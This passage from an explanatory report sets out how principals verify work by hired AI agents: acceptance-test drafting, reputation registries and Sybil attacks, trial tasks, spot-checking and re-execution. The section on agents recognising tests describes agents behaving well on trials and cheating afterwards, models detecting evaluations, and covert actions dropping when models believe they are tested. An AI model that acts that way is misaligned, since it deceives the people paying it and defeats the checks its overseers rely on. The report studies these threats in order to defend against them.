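Sharma proposes a public registry of profiles instead of levels. Each entry would have to state what counts as proof of bad work, roughly what the check costs relative to the price, and how much variation between runs is acceptable.

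### Three drafting failures

A principal can swap the test after both sides have signed. According to Sharma, the July version fixed the web address of the test but not the contents of the file at that address. Suppose the poster contract calls for an image at least 1,000 pixels wide. After signing, the company overwrites that one file with a test for 10,000 pixels, runs it and submits the failure as proof of bad work. The agent loses its deposit and gets a mark on its record, and the company keeps the poster.

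The remedy is to put a hash of the test itself in the contract, so that the parties can detect any change to the file. If the test consists of several files, the parties hash a list of the files' hashes rather than an archive, because two archives of the same files can differ in details such as timestamps. The verifier's signed verdict must also include the hash of the test it ran. In the July version, Sharma required each party to receive the test and compare it with the hash before signing. This is sensible under any version, since an agent can't tell from a hash whether a test is fair.

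Stone's protocol shows what can go wrong when the parties don't fix the test at signing. In its delivery message, the agent specifies which page the verifier should check and what text to find there. The agent can also include a flag that skips automated verification and vouch for its own work instead.

Another failure is an empty acceptance clause, which the July format permitted. Without a test, nobody can prove the work failed, so a payment that looks conditional becomes automatic. Sharma now requires implementations to reject an empty clause. The clause must also contain what its level needs, such as a test program for re-execution or a scoring guide for a jury, each with its hash. A test that passes everything would still meet this rule, so the principal should first try the test on work it knows is bad.

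An agent can also meet a badly written threshold by returning almost nothing. If the contract for sorting the 2,000 customers requires 99% of the returned rows to be correct, an agent can return one correct row and score 100%. Sharma therefore requires a completeness condition, measured against the input, for any job that transforms an input. Here, the agent would have to return a row for each of the 2,000 customers. It could still assign them all to "North", so the contract needs the accuracy threshold too.

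Even a well-protected test can leave out something that matters. The July version included a sentence giving the test priority if it conflicted with the written description of the work. Sharma has since removed that sentence, but the verifier still judges the work by the agreed test. If the brief gives the date of the sale and the test checks only the image size and the logo, a poster with the wrong date passes and the agent gets paid.

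### Steering a party to a weaker level

Zagarella's downgrade attack lowers a requirement by tampering with the risk data. An attacker can also attempt a downgrade during negotiation by altering the list of checks that a party supports. If the strong check seems unavailable, the other party may accept a weaker one.

Sharma limits this by having each facilitator publish a signed capability document that lists its profiles, release modes and sources of assurance. Any change to the list invalidates the signature, and the parties can't use an unsigned document to form a contract. The parties' signatures on the contract protect the level, the profile and the release mode in the same way. If the release mode is missing, the facilitator must treat the contract as on-verification, so deleting the field doesn't get the agent paid early.

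This document describes the facilitator, not the agent. In the July version, Sharma had agents publish the levels they supported but didn't require them to sign the list. Wang and colleagues' descriptors are signed but don't have to list supported levels.

Xu and colleagues note that signatures stop a dishonest registry of agents from forging an entry but not from leaving one out. If the registry hides every agent that supports level 3, the company sees only offers at level 2 and below. The company can protect itself by making level 3 a condition and refusing to sign a contract if no agent meets it.

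A genuine document can also be out of date. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which agents' abilities changed often, about 82% of jobs succeeded when descriptors expired after 5 seconds, but only about 52% when they expired after 60 seconds. When abilities were stable, the success rate stayed near 86% whatever the expiry time. Sharma's capability document has no expiry field, so anyone who keeps a copy has to decide when to fetch a new one.

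## Relying on track record and signed receipts

At level 1 in Wang and colleagues' scheme, the principal checks an agent's track record and hands over the task if the record is good enough. The company with the poster might use this level to have the published poster resized as a web banner. The agent receives nothing private, and a bad banner costs a few cents to redo.

The lookup tests only past conduct on other tasks, so an agent with a spotless record can still return a banner with half the slogan cut off.

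Strangers can't easily fake a company's own history with an agent, but a small company may never have hired that agent before. A shared ledger holds more entries, but the company has to trust the people who wrote them. How good the record must be depends on the task, so the same history may be good enough for work on a banner but not for work on a customer list. Tomašev and colleagues call the public history "reputation" and reserve the word "trust" for the private threshold that a principal sets in a particular context.

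### What a receipt proves

A receipt is a signed, timestamped record that an agent performed a task or delivered a result. Its value as evidence depends on who signed it and what the signer checked first.

If only the agent signs, the receipt ties the agent to a particular file at a particular time, so the agent can't later deny sending it. In Sharma's PACT, the buyer can countersign the delivery, which turns it into a receipt. The countersignature acknowledges that something arrived, and withholding it doesn't count as a verdict on the work. In a stronger design by Tomašev and colleagues, the principal verifies the result before signing a credential that certifies that this agent completed this task, on this date, to this specification.

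Only the credential justifies counting the task as a success. If a ledger counted delivery receipts instead, an agent that always delivered on time but got the date wrong would have a perfect score. Level 1 receipts are used to update the agent's record, so they help the next principal more than the one who collects them.

### Turning a history into a number

Suppose an agent has succeeded on 48 of 50 tasks. Its raw success rate is 96%, but raw rates flatter short records, since an agent with one success in one task scores 100%. A Bayesian estimate corrects for this. It starts from a prior, meaning an assumption about the success rate before any results come in, and updates it with each result. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the mean estimate is

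(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

as if every agent had begun with one success and one failure. For 48 successes in 50 tasks this gives 49/52, or about 94%. The agent with one success gets 2/3, and a newcomer gets 1/2. The uncertainty around the 94% is also calculable: there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 87% and 99%.

All of this assumes that every task has the same chance of success. Suppose 45 of the 50 tasks were resizing jobs, all done correctly, and five were posters with dates and prices, of which the agent got three right. The five posters are the better guide to the next poster, and they give an estimate of 4/7, or about 57%. If all 50 tasks were resizing jobs, the company has almost no evidence about posters, and its estimate should stay close to whatever it would assume about a newcomer. A specialist that takes only difficult posters and gets 40 of 50 right scores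 79%, so it ranks below the resizing agent even though it is the better choice for a poster.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit a single track-record score by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. They suggest replacing the score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. This makes comparisons fairer, but leaves fewer results for each skill, so each estimate is less certain.

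The estimate also assumes that the agent stays the same. Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum specification described earlier, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings are attached to that identity. An owner can also keep the identity and replace the model behind it.

A success rate can be useful even if an agent never makes the same poster twice, provided its chance of making a good one is stable. In the public discussion of the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, one developer went too far in doubting that ratings could work at all because the same agent rarely produces the same result when given the same task twice. The developer's other example, which is harder to answer, is a trading agent that earns 200% in one market and receives a perfect score, then loses money when the market changes. Its score depended on the market conditions as much as on the agent.

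### ERC-8004's feedback registry

ERC-8004 has a public registry where clients rate agents. In the current version, a rating contains a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as uptime or quality. The client can attach a link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. The client can also revoke the rating, which then stays visible but is marked as revoked. Anyone can reply to a rating.

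Earlier rules were stricter. An older text published by Ethereum set scores from 0 to 100 and required an agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. Participants in the discussion argued that the signature did nothing to stop fake identities and only discouraged feedback. The current contract blocks only the agent's owner and its authorised operators from leaving reviews. A dissatisfied client no longer needs the agent's permission to complain, but people who never hired the agent can also rate it. According to HODL FM, the fixed scale was dropped shortly before the January 2026 launch to allow downvotes, percentages with decimals, and revenue figures.

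The registry has no official score. Software can submit a list of reviewers and get back the average of their ratings, but this requires knowing in advance which reviewers to trust.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how people used the registry on three blockchains from its launch to 13 May 2026. It flagged reviewers as coordinated when the money that first funded their accounts traced back to a common source.

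| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings that declare no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

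A shared funder is only a clue, since a platform may fund accounts for unrelated users. But the payment data add to the evidence. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the type of payment that agents there normally charge. Another analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ratings came mostly from ordinary accounts and that agents rarely rated one another.

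Some of the averages are also meaningless. Some reviewers on Base entered revenue in dollars as the rating, and on Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" mix a scale of 0 to 5 with a scale of 0 to 100. Because the contract accepts almost any number, a single rating can move an average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

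Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of ERC-8004's separate registry for independent validation on any of the three chains, so for the first months only the lightest level of verification was available in practice under the specification.

### Fake friends and false complaints

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities. Such attacks ruined most jobs in the simulation by Wang and colleagues when principals hired without a test. Manipulating ratings this way is very cheap. Even if software ignores ratings above 100, one extra rating of 100 raises the median agent's average above 90 on each chain. On Base, that rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent whose payments could be traced had received 70 cents.

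Websites that display the ratings can filter them. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes an explorer that counts distinct clients and gives less weight to accounts with little history. This makes an attack harder, although an attacker can create accounts months ahead. Xiong and colleagues propose that the registry use a median instead of a mean, cap each funder's influence and require evidence of a real transaction. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting influence by who vouches for whom. Agents extend limited trust to one another, and a cluster of fake identities can't increase the total trust it receives from honest agents by adding members.

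Bad ratings can be dishonest too. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation sabotage, in which a principal tries to drive a competitor out of the market by submitting a real task and then falsely reporting that it failed. If both sides can rate each other, a principal that complains may also get a bad rating in retaliation, and one that expects this may keep quiet. Contributors to the ERC-8004 discussion proposed letting an agent put down money to contest a rating before a community panel, but that would cost more than most of these jobs are worth.

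### PACT's work attestations

In PACT, the facilitator, which holds the money, signs a work attestation when a contract ends, so the record of a job doesn't depend on either side's opinion. The attestation identifies the parties, which of them the record is about, and whether that party was the buyer or the seller. It also contains a hash of the delivered work, the amounts paid or forfeited, and one of four outcomes: performed, cured, slashed (the agent lost deposit money) or abandoned.

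Each of these fields counters an attack on the July version, whose attestations recorded little more than that money had moved. An agent could present another agent's attestations as its own, or pass off jobs it had paid for as jobs it had done. Two cooperating identities could fabricate a history by signing each other's records. An agent could also keep its failures off the record by refusing to sign, since recording a failure required the failing party's signature. Now the facilitator must issue an attestation for every finished contract, and only the facilitator's signature is required. In Sharma's example, an agent forfeits its $18 deposit and the attestation records the loss without the agent's consent. An independent verifier's verdict or a missed deadline determines the outcome, which reduces the opportunity for sabotage and retaliation.

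Two cooperating identities can still build a false history by hiring each other for real jobs. The $180 contract from the previous section requires an $18 deposit and 50 cents for verification. If one person controls both buyer and seller, the price and the deposit come back after each job and can fund the next one. Fifty successful jobs would cost about $25 in verification, plus the facilitator's fees, and take a little over two days with the one-hour challenge window. Sharma's rules are a large improvement on two free signatures because they make a false history cost money and require work that passes a test, but they don't show that the buyer was independent of the seller.

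An agent can also choose which attestations to show. Sharma doesn't require facilitators to publish a complete list, and advises against publishing records that identify both parties unless they agree, because such records would reveal a company's suppliers and spending. If the agent with 48 successes and two failures has left out another 20 failures, the estimate should be 49/72, or 68%. A principal therefore needs to know how many contracts the agent has finished as well as how many it can show. PACT leaves it to others to weigh the records.

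### How a good record reduces checking

Tomašev and colleagues expect trusted agents to work with little intervention, while agents with low trust face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight. They don't specify how many good results an agent needs to earn a given amount of freedom, though factories have used explicit rules of this kind for decades.

ISO 2859-1 is an international standard for inspecting batches of goods by sampling. In its 1999 edition, inspection normally starts at a level called normal and moves as results come in:

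- From normal to tightened, if two batches out of any five or fewer in a row fail.
- From tightened back to normal, after five batches in a row pass. If a total of five fail under tightened inspection, inspection stops until the supplier has fixed the problem.
- From normal to reduced, once the supplier has built up a score of 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees. A passing batch adds two or three points, depending on the sampling plan, and a failure resets the score to zero, as does a near miss under some plans.
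- From reduced back to normal, as soon as one batch fails or production becomes irregular.

Reduced inspection begins only after at least ten good batches, and one bad batch ends it. It shrinks the sample but never eliminates it. For a batch of 2,000 items at the standard's usual inspection level, the sample falls from 125 items to 50.

The condition about steady production matters for AI agents. A factory's record predicts its next batch because the same machines make every batch. By the same reasoning, an agent should return to normal checking when its model or owner changes, even if nothing has gone wrong.

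Projects that use BOINC, a system that spreads scientific computing over volunteers' home computers, can check results by sending the same job to two computers and comparing the answers, which doubles the work. BOINC's documentation page *Job replication* describes a method called adaptive replication, which reduces this duplication. The server decides at random whether to send a second copy, with odds that depend on the first computer's measured error rate, and usually sends none if that rate is low. A contributor to the Einstein@Home forum thread *Quorum of one?* believed that most projects had adopted the method.

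A project that runs every job twice can save at most half its computing by dropping the duplicates. If it duplicates only one job in 20 from reliable computers, it needs 1.05 runs per job instead of two and saves about 47%. For AI agents, the saving depends on how much work the check takes, so skipping an easy check saves little.

### Behaving well until the checks relax

Most faulty home computers don't detect that the server has stopped checking them, but an AI agent or its owner may know this and can plan for it.

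Suppose the agent can save 40 cents per poster by secretly using a cheaper image model. The company can reliably detect this when it checks a poster, and it drops the agent the first time it does. If the company checks every poster, the agent does better by being honest as long as its future business with the company is worth more than 40 cents. If a good record has reduced the checks to one poster in 20, an agent that always cheats makes about 20 posters on average by the time it is caught, saving $8. The future business then has to be worth more than $8, 20 times as much as before, to deter cheating.

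A track record on small jobs is less reassuring when the next job is bigger. If the agent earns a dollar on each banner and could sell a copied customer list for $5,000, it would have to lose 5,000 future banner jobs to cancel out its gain from the theft. Fifty good banners show that the agent can make banners and has had no reason so far to do anything else. It may even have made them to get access to the list.

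Lifetime averages are slow to reflect a drop in performance. After 500 successes and then ten failures in a row, the Bayesian estimate is still 501/512, or about 98%. The ISO rule would have tightened inspection at the second failure. A policy for changing levels should therefore be based on recent results, and only on those that were checked, because an unchecked job is not evidence of success. Even checked results can mislead if the check has stopped working unnoticed.

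An agent that gets caught can also start again under a new name. Under a uniform prior, an agent with three successes in ten tasks has an estimated success rate of 33%, while a newcomer's is 50%, so the agent gains by discarding its record. The principal can remove this incentive by giving newcomers a lower starting estimate, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A developer in the ERC-8004 discussion suggested that agents put up money when they register, in proportion to the value of the tasks they want, so that each new name costs something.

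With a track record to rely on, the company can reasonably check its banners less often, provided the agent can't tell which ones the company will check. A track record is a poor reason to stop checking posts before they go out, because the damage from the first bad post may outweigh everything the company saved by skipping those checks.

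## Trial tasks before the real work

A track record may be out of date, and newcomers don't have one. At level 2 of Wang and colleagues' scheme, the principal tests candidates on a small task with a known answer before sending the real one.

Software shortlists the candidates for trial. It first removes agents that fail a hard requirement, such as keeping no logs, then scores the rest on how well the advertised service matches the request, expected performance, any public hints of trustworthiness, and price. Much of this information comes from the agents' own advertisements, so a high rank mostly reflects what agents claim about themselves. The principal tests the top candidates and moves to the next one when a candidate fails.

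For the poster, the company might ask for a small image with the words "Spring sale, 12 May" and have a program read the text back. It could also set a cryptographic puzzle that takes some computing time to solve. This makes running thousands of fake agents more expensive, though it doesn't test drawing.

An agent that passes the poster trial is online, accepts work and can draw legible text today. Checking this is useful when an agent's abilities or permissions change from week to week. The company still can't tell from the trial how the agent will behave on the real job, where it could switch to a cheaper image model or misread the date in a longer brief.

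### What two passes are worth

Suppose 20% of candidate agents are unfit for the job. A fit agent passes a trial 95% of the time, and an unfit one passes 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 760 of the 800 fit agents and 60 of the 200 unfit ones pass one trial. The chance that an agent with one pass is unfit is therefore 60 in 820, or 7.3%.

If a second trial is independent of the first, 722 fit agents and 18 unfit ones pass both, so the chance that an agent who passes both is unfit falls to 18 in 740, or about 2.4%. However, 78 fit agents fail at least one trial and lose the job.

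Independence is a strong assumption. The 30% pass rate might mean that every unfit agent has a 30% chance of passing each time, or that 30% of them always pass this kind of trial and the rest never do. Some image models, for instance, can render four words but not a full poster. In that case, a second four-word trial would remove no more unfit agents, and the chance would stay at about 7.3% however often the company repeated the trial.

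Real trials probably fall in between. The last column of this table shows the results if an agent that passed the first trial has a chance of passing the second that is halfway between its usual pass rate and 100%. That chance is 65% for an unfit agent and 97.5% for a fit one.

| Unfit candidates at the start | After one pass | After two independent passes | After two partly correlated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
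| 20% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 24% | 9.1% | 17% |
| 80% | 56% | 29% | 46% |

A second trial is much more useful if it tests something different, such as placing a logo or fitting a long list of prices on the page.

The starting share of fake agents matters even more, and the company should estimate it for the shortlist rather than the whole market. Fake agents exaggerate to rank highly, so a market with 20% fakes can produce a shortlist that is mostly fakes.

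### The simulation

Wang and colleagues simulated this problem with 100 agents, of which about 70% offered to draw posters and 30% to publish them. Fake agents overstated how well they matched the request. In one version, the principal hired the top-ranked agent for drawing and the top-ranked agent for publishing. In the other, it gave trial tasks to the leading image generators, switched to another candidate after a failure, and applied the stricter rules for high-risk work to the publisher. A job succeeded only if both the drawing and the publishing succeeded.

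When 20% of the agents were fake, about 2% of jobs succeeded without trial tasks and about 66% succeeded with them. When half of the agents were fake, about 40% of jobs succeeded with trial tasks.

The 2% shows how much the fakes dominated the ranking. With 20% fakes, a principal that ignored the ranking and picked both agents at random would find two honest ones 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), almost the same as the success rate with trials. The trials therefore did little more than make up for the bad ranking. With 50% fakes, random picking would find two honest agents only 25% of the time, so the trials had a clearer advantage.

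In the simulation, looking up candidates in the registry took about 110 to 124 milliseconds as the network grew from 20 to 200 agents. Message traffic rose from 3.7 to 19.4 messages per second, mostly because agents have to keep renewing their advertisements. The lookup times don't include the trial itself, which could take far longer with a real image model.

Stale advertisements were a separate source of failure. Hiring an agent based on one failed 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend that advertisements expire after about 15 seconds, which keeps most of the reliability without the heaviest traffic. A trial just before the job should also catch some agents whose advertisements are out of date.

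These results support the general design more than any particular number. The simulation used a single score to represent how well an agent's abilities matched the request, and no AI model drew a poster or attempted a trial. It therefore can't show how often a real trial would expose a bad agent. It also left out the full set of level 3 checks and didn't measure each level's effect separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from trials alone.

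### Known-answer questions and spot-checking

Evidence about real trials comes from older fields. Companies that pay people online to label images or judge text have long used questions with known answers, often called gold questions. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes how requesters insert them into a job to estimate how accurate the results are and how far to trust each worker. Requesters can also use them as an entrance test, which is closest to level 2. Such a test should cover the different kinds of question in the real job, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021).

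Liu, Cai and colleagues used a principal-agent model to work out what makes a good gold question (*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 2025). Its answer should be highly certain, and its format should be similar to that of the ordinary questions. In experiments with paid workers, questions chosen this way revealed the workers' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to give a specific answer.

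The 2018 survey reports that gold questions work worst when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95% of the company's customers live in the North region, an agent that always answers "North" will pass most trials without looking at a postcode. The company should therefore choose trial customers from every region.

Volunteer computing projects, such as those that use BOINC, also face saboteurs who return false results. In *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2002), Sarmenta proposed spot-checking, which takes less computation than duplicating every job. The server checks a random share of jobs, for example by sending out some whose answers it already knows. If a computer gets one wrong, the server discards everything that computer has returned and, if possible, bars it. If one job in ten is a check, the total work rises by only about 11%.

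Discarding the earlier results is what makes this effective, because a false result survives only if the saboteur never gets caught. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives an approximate upper limit on the average share of false results that remain:

*f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / (*r* × *n* × *e*)

Here *f* is the share of computers that are saboteurs, *r* is the share of jobs that are checks, *n* is the number of jobs each computer receives, and *e* is about 2.718. With 20% saboteurs, one check in ten jobs and 50 jobs per computer, the limit is about 1.8%. The limit holds even if a saboteur cheats at the most damaging rate. Doubling the number of jobs per computer halves the limit, so spot-checking works best in long relationships.

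Spot-checking also combines well with voting, in which several computers do each job and the server accepts the majority answer. Sarmenta calculated that if 20% of the computers were saboteurs, voting alone would take more than 32 times the original work to reduce the error rate to one in a million. In simulations, using both methods took only about three times the original work.

A trial before the job gives the principal much less leverage than spot-checking, since the principal has no earlier results to discard and the agent risks nothing by cheating later. Spot-checking is weaker if a barred saboteur can return under a new name, because one that submits a single false result under each name gets caught only one time in ten. Spot-checking also depends on saboteurs being unable to tell which jobs are checks.

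### When an agent can recognise the test

An agent that can tell a trial from real work can do the trial properly and do worse work afterwards. Even if the AI model doesn't plan this itself, the agent's owner could write ordinary software that sends anything resembling a test to an expensive model and everything else to a cheap one.

People have exploited recognisable tests for years. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when a requester uses only a few gold questions, workers see them repeatedly and flag them to one another. In video-quality studies, some workers appeared to infer the expected answers from data attached to the video files. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports that researchers redesigned the test clips to remove this clue, then used them to reject 38.8%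 of submissions. The remaining workers passed a separate set of hidden checks 97.5% of the time.

Workers who passed the old test clips rated lightly compressed video much worse than the original, and so did workers who took no test. Workers who passed the new clips saw almost no difference, as theory predicts. A test that workers can recognise can therefore lead a principal to trust the wrong people.

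Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a competition for shopping agents in which the top of the ranking filled up with entries that returned stored answers instead of shopping.

Today's models are very good at recognising conventional tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It usually recognised the tests by their format, such as a question that read like an exam. A trial task that asks for a tiny poster with four words and no company name might be just as easy to recognise.

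Recognition is harder when the material is more varied. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test records and real ones. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test record was rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time. Within each of the three companies that had several models in the study, the newest model did best.

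Both experiments asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on the setting. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. An agent's ability to recognise a test is reason enough for a company to be cautious when hiring it from a stranger, because the owner may have a financial motive to exploit that ability.

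### Disguising trials and mixing them in

The obvious response is to make trials look like real work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a model write the next reply. On three measures of test recognition, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. The company could send candidates an old poster brief, with the dates changed so that an agent can't find the finished poster online.

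Using invented customers for the sorting job keeps the real list private, but the agent may find them easier to recognise as fake. The company has to make them realistic in every detail the agent will see, including misspelt street names and missing postcodes.

Work with side effects is even harder to trial. An agent asked to publish on a test account may notice that the account has no followers, while a trial on the real account could cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of outside tools. A model asked to pick out the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and other aids. Those aids came from OpenAI's internal systems, and a small company is unlikely to have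 anything comparable for a social network.

Some tasks look like tests whatever their format. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a model may reasonably suspect a test when it gets a high-stakes task that people don't yet give to AI systems.

Running tests separately from paid work can also reveal them to the agent. Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V2 Canary*, an Internet-Draft that has since expired, specified covert tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Each test begins with three to five turns of realistic conversation, and the operator replaces some of the prompts every month. But no buyer pays for the test sessions, so an agent that can see the payment may know which sessions are real. Stone postponed mixing tests into paid work until a later version, partly to keep test prompts away from buyers, and acknowledged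 that scores from separate sessions predict behaviour with real buyers but don't guarantee it.

Mixing trials into the real work removes this clue. When BOINC projects randomly duplicate a reliable computer's jobs, the check is itself real work. According to *SETI@home* (2025), an account of the project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, this cut the share of the project's computing power used for checking from half to a few percent. A principal can also randomly check an agent's real deliveries, so there is no artificial task for the agent to recognise.

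Known-answer questions work well for sorting 2,000 customers into regions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* reports a rule of thumb that the number of these questions should be the square root of the number of answers each worker gives, or about 45 here. The company could scatter 45 invented customers through the list, adding only about 2% to the work. If the agent gets 10% of rows wrong at random, there is a 99% chance it will get at least one of the 45 wrong, but the chance falls to 36% if it gets only 1% of rows wrong.

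A company that needs only one poster has no other orders to hide a trial among. It could order two posters without saying which one it needs, but that doubles the price. Trials make more sense with an agent that the company uses every week, because it can occasionally include one among its regular orders.

Trial tasks mixed into the real work also come too late to protect what the agent receives with that work. The company could give the 45 invented customers email addresses that it controls. A message to one of those addresses would suggest that the customer list had leaked, but it would arrive too late to prevent the leak.

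## Checking the delivered work

Track records and trials are evidence about other jobs, but once the agent delivers, the principal can examine the work itself. Checking procedures differ in what they require, what they cost and which faults they miss.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a check that the parties set before work begins and run on the delivered result. The verifier needs the test and the delivered file, and gets a pass or a fail, often with a list of what failed. In Sharma's example, a disputed data file has too few rows, and too many of them are in the wrong format.

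Running such a test takes little effort, as in Sharma's example contract, but writing it can take more. A program that reads the text off a poster and compares it with the brief may take longer to write than drawing the poster, so writing one makes most sense for a company that orders posters every week.

A pass shows that the result has the properties the test measured, and some tests measure very little. In *Pramana*, a protocol for checking claims that agents make to one another, for example, an agent can claim that two things are similar and attach a similarity score, which software then recalculates. If the agent attaches no score, the claim counts as verified as long as the calculation runs, even if it finds hardly any similarity. *Pramana* (2026) advises regulated users to reject such results.

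If the work has an effect outside the delivered file, the test should check for that effect, as with the copied file described earlier. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) gives a similar example, a deleted file. For the company's post, the test should check the social media page.

### Repeating the whole job

In full re-execution, the verifier runs the task again and compares the two outputs byte for byte, which requires the same program, input and computing environment as the agent used. This works well for sorting 2,000 customers into regions with a lookup table, because the same table and list always give the same answer. A match shows only that the agent ran the agreed program correctly, so if the table puts a postcode in the wrong region, both outputs will contain the same mistake.

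The two runs must also use the same input. Sharma requires the agent to deliver a hash of the input it used, because otherwise a challenger could repeat the job on a different customer list and present the mismatch as proof of bad work.

The more serious problem is that an AI model can give different answers to the same input. Models usually generate each word partly at random, and small differences in hardware can change an answer even when the randomness is turned off. Suppose an agent uses a model to label 2,000 customer comments as positive, negative or neutral, and each comment has a 99.5% chance of getting the same label on a second run. The chance that all 2,000 labels match is 0.995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An honest agent would almost certainly fail the check and could lose its deposit.

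Sharma points out that the same variation gives a dishonest agent an excuse. If it made up some of the labels, it can blame any mismatch on the model, and nobody can disprove this. This is why Sharma's proposed registry would require each procedure to include a limit on acceptable variation.

Choosing how many differing labels to allow is difficult. About ten of the 2,000 labels would differ by chance, so a limit of 20 would clear nearly every honest agent. But an agent that deliberately changed five labels would usually pass too, with about 15 differences. If those five labels were for comments reporting a dangerous product, the check would miss the changes that mattered most.

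Another approach is to remove the variation. *HadAgent* (2026) describes a network in which computers run a model with its weights (the numbers that define the model), input and word-choice settings all fixed, so that another computer can reproduce the output. Few hired agents can work this way, because the company can't obtain the weights of a closed commercial model, and an agent that browses the web may find different pages an hour later. The verifier can still repeat the parts of a job that don't vary, such as fetching a stored file or comparing hashes, and use another method for the rest.

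### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Bisection lets a verifier settle a dispute about a long computation by rerunning only one step. Suppose a job has a million steps, and a challenger who repeated it got a different result. Each side has a hash of the computation's state after every step. They compare the hashes at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the two runs diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The two sides then halve that section in the same way, and after about 20 comparisons they have found the step where the runs diverged, which the verifier reruns. The number of comparisons grows logarithmically, so a job twice as long needs only one more.

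Bisection reduces the verifier's work, but the challenger usually still has to repeat the whole job to find out whether there is anything to dispute. Bisection also has the same problem with AI models as full re-execution, because the first difference it finds may be ordinary variation.

### AgentCity's procedures for three kinds of output

An appendix to Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity design matches the checking procedure to the kind of output, and each task's contract records the choice.

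For deterministic outputs, such as a sorted list, a document's hash, or structured data converted into a table with a fixed format, the agent submits the result with a proof that software can check. For a sorted list, the proof shows that the order is correct. This procedure uses the fewest resources of the three, but its strength depends on the proof. Some of the proofs Ruan and Zhang allow are just a hash of the input and output, which shows that nobody altered the pair afterwards. To check whether the output is right, the verifier would also need a reference answer or would have to recompute the output.

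For outputs that vary but are measurable, several agents do the same job and the software compares their results. The rule for agreement depends on the task:

- For labels such as positive, negative and neutral, two of three runs must agree.
- For a list of names extracted from a document, two runs must overlap by at least 85%. The overlap is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 names that share 18 score 18/22, or 82%, and fail. If they share 19, they score 19/21, or 90%, and pass.
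- For a numerical estimate, the standard deviation of three runs must be below a set limit, such as 5% of their mean.

An agent that misses the time limit (five minutes by default) drops out of the comparison and loses part of its deposit. The published pseudocode cannot apply the last two rules as written, because it stores only hashes of the outputs, and nobody can calculate an overlap or a standard deviation from hashes.

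A person has to approve subjective outputs, such as a strategy paper, a public announcement or a legal draft, before any step that depends on them can start. Other steps continue in the meantime. A legal draft goes to a reviewer with legal expertise. The company's poster would also need a person's approval.

Ruan and Zhang estimate how likely each procedure is to catch different kinds of cheating. These estimates are assumptions for a model of the economy, not measurements.

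| Kind of cheating | Hash check | Comparison of three runs | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting a different output | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Changing the meaning but keeping the format | About 0% | 33–67% | 70–90% |
| Manipulating the use of computing resources | About 0% | About 0% | 20–40% |
| Working slowly on purpose | About 0% | 67% | Over 90% |

### When the runs share a model

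If each of three independent runs has a 50% chance (the middle of the 33–67% range) of exposing a subtle change of meaning, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But runs that use the same model tend to miss the same things. Ruan and Zhang represent this overlap with a correlation between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the chance falls to about 69%. At 1 it is 50%, the same as for a single run, although the principal pays for three.

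Even the 87.5% is too high for a majority vote. It is the chance that at least one of the three runs exposes the change, but the procedure accepts any output that two of the three runs support. The chance that at least two of three independent runs expose the change is 50%, the same as for one run. If two of the three agents collude, the chance is zero.

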